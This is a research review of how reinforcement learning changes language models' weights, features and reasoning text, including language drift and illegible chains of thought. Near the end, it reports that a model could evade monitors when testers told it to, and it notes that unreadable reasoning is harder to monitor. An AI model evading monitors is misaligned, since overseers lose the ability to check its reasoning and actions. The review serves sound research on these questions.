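Unlike AlphaZero, a language model begins RL with concepts it has already learned from human text. Researchers can compare the same model before and after RL to find out how much of that learning survives. They have looked for changes in the model's weights (the parameters that multiply its internal numbers), its features and its behavior.

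In most of these comparisons, RL changed the weights and features less than supervised fine-tuning did. But most of the studies used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on mathematics, often for only a few hundred steps. They also compared models with each other, not with people, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether a model's concepts stay human-like.

### How many weights change

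*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86% of the original weights.

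These figures depend partly on how computers store numbers. Most RL software runs the model with weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the program rounds the weight. A typical RL step moves a weight by about 0.000003. For a weight of 0.02, the change must reach about 0.00008 to survive rounding, which would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

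The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up. In five models, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, although training was acting on about 99% of them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured the precise copy directly in a model with 30 billion parameters and found that only 0.54% of the weights were the same after an update.

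SFT usually takes larger steps, so more of its changes survive rounding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) increased RL's step size, and most of the apparent difference between the two disappeared.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the rule used. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored any change of up to 0.00001, but Zhu and colleagues object that the gap between neighboring bfloat16 numbers grows with the size of the weight. Their own rule in effect checks whether the stored number is identical. By this rule, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, this stricter rule gives 53.8%, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, got 77.4% with the fixed threshold. They also found exceptions to the general pattern, including an SFT model that left 60% of its weights unchanged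 and an RL model that left only 47% unchanged.

### Where the changes land

Zhu and colleagues think where the changes occur matters more than how many there are. They used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix of weights as a sum of simple patterns and ranks them by how strongly they affect the matrix's output. SFT noticeably changed the directions and strengths of the strongest patterns, while RL barely changed either. RL also changed fewer of the weights that contribute most to these patterns than chance would predict.

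In their explanation, each RL step keeps the model's predictions close to what they were before the step. The structure left by pretraining makes some weights easier than others to change without disturbing those predictions, and rounding hides the small changes that RL makes to the other weights.

To test the second part, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the weights in two layers without changing what the network computes. Separate RL runs on the same model normally change many of the same weights. This overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. Pretraining therefore influences where RL changes the weights, as well as providing its starting point.

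The first part of the explanation limits only the change made in a single step, and thousands of small steps can add up to a large change. The study included two models from ProRL, a project that continued RL for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Only 38.4% and 36.3% of these models' weights stayed unchanged, the lowest figures for any of the RL models compared. Even after such a long run, the strongest patterns had barely changed.

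### Few changed weights and large changes in function

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's concepts have changed. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, gives both a weight of 1, and becomes active when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 1.5. The unit then detects when both inputs are present. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes only one of the three parameters, but the unit now detects when at least one input is present, which is a different concept. Doubling the original threshold and both weights would change every parameter but leave the concept the same.

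RL changes individual weights far less than this, but it can change hundreds of millions of them. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every matrix of the network. The rank of the changes, which is the number of independent directions they cover, averaged more than 99% of the maximum, so the changes can affect a matrix's response to almost any input. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same model, and it did at least as well on their tests.

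Wu and colleagues found another sign that the changes matter when they merged the weights of pairs of models trained separately from the same starting point. The merged model did better at school mathematics than the pair's average when both models had been trained with SFT, but worse when both had been trained with RL. RL seems to have produced changes that work together, but not when mixed with another model's.

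In each layer, the changes from two RL runs were nearly at right angles, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. This can happen even though separate runs tend to change the same weights, because one run may increase a weight that the other decreases. In one set of weights that Zhu and colleagues examined, two runs both changed 58% of the weights that either one changed, compared with 43% expected by chance.

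### Comparing features with a crosscoder

Changes in features are closer to changes in concepts. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each model would produce two unrelated lists of features, so researchers use a crosscoder, which fits one list to both models. As the two models process the same text, the crosscoder calculates how active each feature is from both of their representations. It then uses these activities a<sub>k</sub> to rebuild both:

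$$h^{\text{before}} \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k \qquad\qquad h^{\text{after}} \approx b' + \sum_k a_k d'_k$$

Each feature has a direction d<sub>k</sub> in the earlier model and a direction d′<sub>k</sub> in the later one. Training penalizes a feature's activity in proportion to the combined length of its two directions. A feature therefore gets a long direction in a model only if it helps to rebuild that model's representations. The relative norm compares the two lengths:

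$$\text{relative norm} = \frac{\|d'_k\|}{\|d_k\| + \|d'_k\|}$$

Here the length of a direction is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The table gives examples with three entries.

| Direction before training | Direction after training | Relative norm | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | 0.5 | Shared |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | New |
| (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Lost |
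| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0.75 | More important after training |
| (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 0.5 | Shared |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. The feature's two directions have the same length, giving a score of 0.5, which means that the feature helps to describe both models equally. But the directions are at right angles, so the feature may affect the two models' later computation quite differently.

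### SFT and RL on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) versions of two Qwen models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT versions imitated a larger model's worked solutions. The RL versions wrote their own solutions and were scored only on the final answer. The researchers fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of each version and its base model.

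Most features had scores close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT also produced many features with scores above 0.8 and a noticeable number near 0, so it seems to have added some features and removed others. RL produced few features in either range. Results were similar for a Llama model.

Shi and colleagues listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each of five points during SFT and RL. Many features on the first SFT list stayed on the later ones, but the RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training.

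The models' performance outside mathematics was consistent with this. On common-sense questions, the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 50.5% after RL and hardly changed after SFT.

To explain such gains, the researchers collected questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the RL version got right. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active in the RL version on these questions in all five of their tests. Switching these features off made the RL versions fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test and the model. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the errors.

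Shi and colleagues conclude that RL mostly strengthens a small set of features the base model already had, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They tested the RL versions only on questions those models had answered correctly, where any disturbance could only lower the score, and the base models only on questions those models had gotten wrong, where any change could only raise it. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random would correct about a quarter of its errors, and several of the gains are no larger than that. Switching off all the features also left more than half of the RL versions' successes intact, so other changes must account for much of the improvement.

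The difference between SFT and RL may come from the learning rate or the training text rather than from reward itself. The SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times as high as the RL runs and trained the model on another model's writing. Mukherjee and colleagues think RL changes few weights mainly because it trains a model on text close to what it would already write. They also found that few weights changed after a form of SFT that trains a model on its own successful answers. If they are right, training on synthetic data from a different model could change a model's concepts more than RL does.

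### Tracking one set of features during RL

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, fitted a single sparse autoencoder to the original model and a series of checkpoints saved during RL. They then held its 12,288 features fixed and measured how each feature's average activity changed. They mainly used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on mathematics for 600 steps.

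Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the layers closest to the output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of steps. Some of those that grew weaker responded to the things and units in a problem.

RL rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared inside a special tag or box. Du and colleagues therefore also counted correct answers and correctly formatted answers separately. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's representation and tested the model again.

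| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers about 80% of RL's improvement, but the table shows that most of this improvement was in formatting. The increase in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance. After another 2,000 steps of RL, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training seemed to improve the mathematics.

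Another result suggests that RL can affect a computation without adding a new feature for it. When Du and colleagues removed a set of features involved in arithmetic from the RL model, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. Strengthening the same features in the original model recovered little of RL's gain. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the RL model but faded in the original.

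### Whether old features can reveal new concepts

A set of features fitted mainly to the original model could make a new concept look like an old one. Suppose the set contains a feature with the direction (1, 0), and RL creates a concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6). When the new concept has a strength of 5, it adds (4, 3) to the representation. The old feature accounts for the 4, and the 3 becomes part of the reconstruction error. A researcher who looks only at the features would conclude that RL had strengthened the old feature.

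Du and colleagues reduced this risk by including the RL checkpoints when they fitted the autoencoder. But these checkpoints were so similar to the original model that a rare new concept would have had little influence on the fit. The autoencoder did not account for 52% of the variation in the original model's representations and 54% in the final model's. The small increase makes a large set of new concepts unlikely in the data they examined, but the unexplained variation could contain concepts that the method missed.

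They also measured the changes only at the last token of each problem, before the model had written any of its solution, so they could have missed a concept that the model uses only in the middle of a solution. The paper describes a synthetic test of whether the method can detect known new features, but gives no results from it.

The crosscoders that Shi and colleagues used are better suited to finding new concepts, because they give the earlier and later models equal weight. But they were fitted to text that was half general writing and half reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a different model. If the RL versions use some concepts mainly in their own solutions, those concepts may seldom have been active in that text.

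### Stronger and more varied internal activity

After RL, a model could also use the same features differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated how much removing each connection between a network's components would affect the model's ability to predict its own answer. They used mathematics problems that the model solved both before and after RL.

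In most of their comparisons, the connections had larger effects on average after RL, and the effects were less concentrated in a few connections. In one comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems, the average effect rose by 19% for a DeepSeek model and 14% for a Mistral model, both trained on their own newly generated answers. A Qwen model trained on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers did not show the same pattern.

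Stronger connections don't imply new concepts, because RL could have made more of the network take part in computing the same distinctions. But the result does show that the way information moves through a model can change measurably while its features stay similar and its weights stay mostly unchanged.

### Whether RL adds abilities or only sharpens them

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at those it could already solve. They often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

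$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises this to 90% for one problem but lowers it to zero for the other.

| Model | Average with one attempt | Average with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 99.9% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL models did better than base models with few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026). One interpretation is that RL makes a model better at choosing among solutions it can already produce.

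Du and colleagues got a similar result with 29 school mathematics problems that a base model got wrong on its first attempt and solved after RL. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all of them. On problems of this kind, showing a model a few worked examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly as much as RL, which raised it to 76.0%. On harder problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

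*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for sharpening. A language model's representations of different contexts often point in similar directions, so rewarding a word in one context tends to make it more likely in others too. The model mostly samples words to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding its own answers tends to make those words even more likely.

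ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the main counterexample in this debate. It argues that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve if it continues for long enough. This is compatible with the results from shorter runs, because a short experiment could miss much of what RL eventually does. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps and mostly concerned format, while improvements in mathematics came more slowly.

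### Starting probabilities and partial credit

Clay and colleagues directly tested how much the base model's abilities matter. They used RL to train models to produce a particular movie quotation, rewarding only exact matches. The result depended heavily on how likely each model was to produce the quotation before training.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
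| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT on the quotation | 42.8% | 100.0% |

A model that never produces the right answer never receives a reward to learn from, but partial credit can solve this problem. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the quotation, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained another Qwen model on a single competition math problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the final answer counted, but to 92.2% when the model received credit for intermediate steps. The model combined partial arguments into solutions that differed from the reference solution.

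RL can therefore make a model reliably do something it almost never did before. But this doesn't show that the model gained new concepts, because it may have combined ones it already had. The partial credit also depended on five steps from a known solution, so the reward steered the model toward steps that people had already identified. AlphaZero needed no such help, partly because a player facing an equally weak opponent can win some games from the start.

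Clay and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which random rewards improved a Qwen model's mathematics. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from strengthening existing tendencies. But training a version of OLMo 3, another open model, with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its accuracy on school problems from 86% to about 32%.

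### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) used the name "RL's Razor" for the idea that, among the ways of succeeding at a new task, RL favors those that keep a model's predictions close to the original ones. Suppose a base model answers A with a probability of 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5, and both A and B are correct. The closest model that is always right never answers C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so it answers A with a probability of 0.4 and B with 0.6. Its KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or about 0.69. A model trained to imitate a teacher that always answers A is also always right, but its divergence is log 5, or about 1.61.

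RL tends toward the first kind of solution because the model learns from its own answers, whereas in SFT the example answers determine which solution it reaches. This could explain why RL damages abilities that the new task doesn't use less than SFT does. It also gives some reason to expect RL to preserve concepts learned from human text, since the model still uses them to make similar predictions.

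That expectation has limits because similar predictions don't guarantee similar internal concepts, and a model that stays as close as possible to its starting point may still move far if the task requires it. Rewarding a model for solving problems also doesn't directly preserve concepts it needs only for predicting how people write. The leading developers' RL runs are much larger than those in these experiments. Changes in a model's wording are a separate question from changes in its concepts.

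### Testing for human-like concepts before and after RL

A more direct test would give the odd-one-out task to the same model before and after RL and use its internal representations as well as its answers. If the score fell after RL, applying a linear transformation to the representations would help show whether the model had lost human concepts or only changed how much weight it gives them.

Training on mathematics may have little effect on how a model groups animals and furniture, so an unchanged score on THINGS would be weak evidence that RL leaves the model's concepts unchanged. Researchers would also need human judgments about material that RL covers, such as which two of three proofs use the same idea or which two programs have the same kind of error. Comparing the RL model with one trained for the same number of steps to imitate its own correct answers would help separate the effect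 of reward from the effect of further training.

Even this would not settle Leo Gao's concern that a model might keep human concepts for predicting people while relying on other concepts to solve problems. Researchers could test for this by removing the human-like concepts from the model before and after RL and comparing how much its problem-solving suffers. A smaller loss after RL would suggest that the model had come to depend on them less.

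## Studies of how reasoning text departs from ordinary language

Reinforcement learning can change how a model writes even if its concepts stay the same. The change is easiest to see in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Some recent models write reasoning that people struggle to read. Researchers use the term "language drift" when a model's wording or word meanings move away from ordinary human use. Strange wording could mean that a model has acquired unfamiliar concepts or that it is writing about familiar ones in a new way.

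### Why rewarding only the answer leaves the wording free

Let x be a question, z a piece of reasoning and y the correct answer. If RL rewards only the final answer, the model's expected reward is its probability of getting that answer right,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

where π(z|x) is the probability that the model writes z, and π(y|x,z) is the probability that it then answers correctly. Suppose the model sometimes writes "Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens" and sometimes "nb12 pn4". If it gives the right answer 90% of the time after either one, both earn the same average reward, so RL doesn't favor the readable version. SFT on human solutions does, because it trains the model to imitate their wording.

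The model's wording is partly constrained at first. The model learned to reason from human text, so ordinary phrases probably lead it to correct answers more often than invented ones do. But if another phrasing comes to work equally well, the reward doesn't prevent the model from switching to it.

### Drift in a game with pictures

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied language drift in a game where a speaker and a listener saw the same two computer-drawn scenes, and the speaker had to describe one so that the listener could pick it out. The speaker had already learned to write English captions from human examples. When the researchers then trained the same network on the game's reward, it began to lose its knowledge of English. According to Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, the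 meanings of words also shifted. A listener that trains alongside the speaker can learn the new meanings, so the two can keep winning with messages that people would misunderstand.

The game could be played well in ordinary language. In a test with people, the speaker could only choose among captions that others had written. Listeners identified the right one of two similar pictures 81% of the time when the speaker chose a caption at random, and 97% of the time when the speaker chose one that distinguished the pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore tried freezing the captioning network and using the reward only to train a second component, which chose among 20 captions the network produced. This worked better with human listeners than the other methods they tested.

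### Mixed languages and unreadable passages

Similar problems appeared in large language models in 2025, when the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller recount that penalizing language mixing made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance. They also point out that bilingual people switch languages in conversation, so it is unclear how much of the switching was drift.

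Later that year, Jose reported that several reasoning models sometimes wrote unreadable passages, and that removing these passages considerably lowered performance. This would mean the models were using text that looked like nonsense to people, but part of the evidence turned out to be unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 with a different company running the model. The test used 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o gave the reasoning higher scores the harder it was to read.

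| Result | Jose's original test | Repeated test |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The same model should not have become clearer and more accurate just because another company ran it, so a fault in the first company's setup probably produced much of the gibberish. In a reply, Jose accepted this criticism and agreed that some of his paper's claims lack good evidence.

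He still thinks models get some use from unreadable text. It could be better than no reasoning but worse than clear reasoning, which would fit the results. On the questions with the least readable reasoning in the original test, 78% of the answers were wrong, compared with 48% for the same questions in the repeated test. The repeated test did not check what happens when the unreadable passages are missing.

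OpenAI's o3 model also produced strange text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about chains of thought, argues that this is unlikely to be an efficient code, since an efficient code would not repeat a word for no reason. The commenter thinks o3's writing drifted because nothing in its training rewarded a human-like style. If so, some strange text may have no function.

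### A measure of drift and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller tried to establish when drift can happen and whether developers can prevent it without a cost. They define a model's language drift as

$$\text{drift}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where D is the KL divergence, and P(z,y|x) is the probability that human language would continue question x with reasoning z and answer y. The symbol 𝔼<sub>x</sub> means an average over questions. Drift is zero if the model writes and answers exactly as people would, and it is high if the model gives a very low probability to things people are likely to write. Nobody can calculate P, but the theorems only require that it exists.

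Sullivan and Koller proved three results for reasoning and answers of limited length:

- RL that rewards only the final answer puts no limit on drift. However much drift one specifies, a model can reach it without its expected reward ever falling.
- SFT does put a limit on drift, which depends on the starting model and the example data.
- Whatever limit developers set on drift, a higher limit would allow a higher expected reward.

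The proof of the first result uses the reasoning that people would be least likely to write for each question. It constructs a series of models that come closer and closer to always writing that reasoning, followed by the best answer. The expected reward never falls along the series, even as human-like reasoning almost disappears.

The theorem establishes what the reward allows, but not what training usually does. Sullivan and Koller count any series of models whose expected reward never falls as an RL run, including series that no training program would produce. They acknowledge that RL tends to stay close to the base model ("RL's Razor"). The theorem also concerns reward alone, without the KL penalty that developers often add.

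The limit for SFT may be too high to matter. In the proof, it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the example data. If some text is a million times less likely in the examples than in human language, the limit is about a million or more. A model that made every human text a million times less likely than it is in human language would almost never write anything recognizable, yet its drift would be only log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, far below the limit.

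### Whether higher rewards require unreadable reasoning

Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift includes the model's answers as well as its reasoning, so a model can drift without any change in its wording. The third theorem therefore may not imply that making reasoning more readable must lower performance, although it seems to and their abstract suggests it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people choose the right one 90% of the time however they word their reasoning. The table shows several models' drift on this question.

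| Model | Correct answers | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and answers exactly as people do | 90% | 0 |
| Same reasoning text as people | 99% | 0.14 |
| Same reasoning text as people | 99.9% | 0.37 |
| Same reasoning text as people | 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| Same reasoning text as people | 100% | Infinite |
| Writes gibberish half the time, otherwise does what people do | 90% | 0.69 |

A model that writes perfect English and is always right has infinite drift, because it never gives the wrong answer that people sometimes give. The proof of the third theorem relies on this. If drift were measured only on the reasoning text, this model would have no drift and the highest possible reward, and the theorem would fail. The theorem therefore does not show that reasoning must become unreadable. In the table, a model that writes gibberish half the time has less drift than one that writes perfect English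 and is right 99.9999% of the time.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that a changed answer after the same reasoning is still language drift. Their example is a task so hard that people usually reason incorrectly and get the wrong answer. If a model kept writing the same incorrect reasoning but gave correct answers, the text would no longer mean to the model what it means to people.

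This reply works only if the model keeps writing incorrect reasoning. The model could instead write a correct argument that people rarely think of. A new proof in plain English would count as drift because people were very unlikely to write it, but mathematicians could still read it. The measure can't distinguish an unfamiliar idea from an unfamiliar way of expressing one. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't establish how much reward a model would lose under a given limit. In the table, raising accuracy from 90% to 99.9% adds only 0.37 of drift.

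The direct evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's penalty on mixed languages lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which small models rewarded only for accuracy completely stopped keeping to the intended language. Adding a reward for language consistency corrected this without lowering accuracy. Both results concern which language a model writes in, so they don't settle whether readable reasoning in general lowers performance.

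### Testing whether other models can follow the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller did not expect RL to cause much drift on tasks the model could nearly do already, because RL tends to stay close to the base model. They predicted that drift would appear when a task required new behavior, since a model searching for new ways to solve a problem may also start to write about it differently.

To test this, they trained small base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with RL and five times with SFT on worked solutions. They then gave three other small models the beginning of each piece of reasoning, from none of it to 90%, and had them predict the trained model's answer. The test builds on earlier designs, including one from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar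 and Ippolito, 2026).

The readers didn't see the question, so they couldn't ignore the reasoning and solve the problem themselves. A guess counted as successful if it matched the writer's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. For example, a reader could usually guess $16 after seeing most of a calculation that added $12 for notebooks and $4 for pens.

Sullivan and Koller subtracted the readers' success with SFT text from their success with RL text, plotted the difference, and summarized it as the area under the curve. A negative number means the RL text was harder to follow. In the last column, the readers were the other four models of the same type trained by the same method.

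| Model | Base accuracy | After RL | After SFT | RL text compared with SFT text | Same, with readers of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

All three base models kept writing after they had answered, often inventing another question and answering that too. The program scored only the last answer, which gave Qwen a base accuracy of 20%, although its first answer was correct in another 41% of cases. Learning when to stop accounts for about two thirds of Qwen's improvement under RL. Llama and Gemma could solve very few of the problems before RL, so they had more to learn.

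As predicted, RL made the text harder to follow than SFT did for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen. Differences in accuracy don't explain this, because the results were similar (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01) when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with nearly the same accuracy. They also checked whether the reasoning affected the answers by replacing it with reasoning about a different problem, which lowered the probability of the original answer in every model they trained.

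Still, the evidence that new behavior causes drift comes from only three models, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The experiment also has no readability scores for the base models. SFT trained the models on clear worked solutions, so it may have made their writing clearer, while RL may have left it mostly unchanged. RL text would then be harder to follow than SFT text even if RL had caused no drift.

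The score can also depend on the order of the reasoning. In one published example, Llama's RL version begins a problem about DVD sales by restating the number of customers, while the SFT version starts calculating immediately. Both texts are ordinary English, but a reader who sees only the first half of each may find it easier to predict the answer from the SFT version.

Sullivan and Koller infer from the last column that separate RL runs on Llama and Gemma drifted in different directions, since the resulting models had trouble following one another's reasoning. But the SFT versions all imitated the same solutions, which would make their writing similar and so easier for one another to follow. Qwen's RL versions followed one another much better than its SFT versions did, so RL doesn't always produce writing that other models struggle to follow.

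The text in this experiment was also much more readable than the strangest examples from leading models. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and plan to test more data sets and the third theorem.

### What developers report about recent models

The best evidence on larger models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The text is often abbreviated and full of jargon, and a few passages are almost completely unreadable. In about 2,900 automated test sessions, Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible reasoning than the three earlier Claude models in the comparison. In one case, it used the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of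 an English sentence.

Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand samples of the model's behavior during RL. Unreadable reasoning appeared in a few kinds of task when the model reasoned at length. The most extreme case was a card puzzle near the end of training, where the model began in understandable language but gradually became incomprehensible in most long attempts. A published extract contains invented terms, chains of card symbols and arrows, skull emojis and the German word "verdammt" ("damn").

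Parts of the extract can still be interpreted, however. "Celled" appears to mean that a card is in a temporary space, "t2" seems to be a column of cards, and "FULL" seems to mean that no temporary space is left. Anyone who plays this kind of game has these concepts, even if they would need help with the notation. The model also usually returned to more normal wording before it replied to a person or used a tool, so it could evidently still write ordinary English.

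These findings show that unreadable reasoning can arise during RL in a leading model, without the hosting problem that affected the tests of DeepSeek-R1. They don't show whether the strange notation helped the model solve the puzzle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found these later models communicated more clearly than earlier Fable and Mythos models, but their reasoning may not be clearer. Unreadable reasoning is harder to monitor, but readable reasoning doesn't guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* indicates that the model could evade monitors when testers told it to.

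### Drift in words and drift in concepts

Most of the strange text in these studies could be odd wording for human concepts. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means the same as "Only owners can merge." They also cite *Large language models do not always need readable language* (2026), which used prompts to compress ordinary text into a form that language models can read but people can't. The compressed text came from ordinary language, so it didn't need any new concepts.

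Researchers could test for this by rewriting a model's reasoning in plain English and giving it back to the model. If the model reached the same answers as often, the unusual wording probably conveyed nothing that plain English couldn't. A drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because the rewriting might have introduced mistakes, or the model might be better at using its own style.

A familiar word with a new meaning is easier to overlook, because the text still reads as English. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, grooming a dog costs $100 before a discount, and the RL-trained version of Llama calls this "the total cost of the dog". It then calculates the discounted price of the grooming correctly. In another, the model writes two fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23", which is correct only if the first number is subtracted from the second. Either could be a careless mistake rather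 than a new convention. To tell, researchers would need to find the same usage in many solutions. Even if the model uses these expressions consistently, the price of a service and subtraction are still human concepts.

A model could invent a term for a concept that has no human word, describe it in a long phrase, or use it only in internal computation, so that it never appears in the text. How readable the text is therefore doesn't show whether the model's concepts are familiar to people. None of these studies found a concept that people lack, but they were mostly designed to examine what models write. To look for one, researchers could fit a crosscoder to the versions of a model from before and after RL, using reasoning that the later version wrote. They would then have to show that the model needs a new feature to reach its answers, and that people can't describe what the feature represents.

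## Public records of where training compute and data now go

Most of the experiments on RL used small models and short runs. Their implications for leading models depend partly on how much RL those models receive and how much of their other training data still comes from people. Developers publish little about either. The public information consists of exact amounts that some developers disclose, estimates by outside researchers, and claims that are hard to check, such as a company's statement that its RL is "large-scale".

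### Reinforcement learning's share of training

Compute is the amount of calculation that training requires. Pretraining once took 90–99% of it, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, with contributors from Google DeepMind.

The table gives figures for later models. DeepSeek disclosed its figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the developers of an open model disclosed theirs in *Olmo 3* (2025). Epoch AI estimated the amounts for o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Two news reports, Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* and Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, relay xAI's claims about its model Grok 4. Cursor described its programming model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The last row comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026),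 in which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the company's training. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online commenter relays Anthropic's clarification that the total includes RL.

| Model | Published figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Post-training took 5,000 of 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% | Disclosed |
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | Pretraining took most of the GPU-hours, and post-training lasted about nine days | Disclosed |
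| o1 (2024) | Reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining | Estimated |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining | Estimated |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL took ten times as much compute as Grok 3's and ran at "pretraining scale" | Asserted |
| Composer 2 (2026) | "Large-scale" RL followed additional pretraining | Asserted |
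| Most Claude models released in 2026 | All training, including RL, took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Disclosed, but only as a total |

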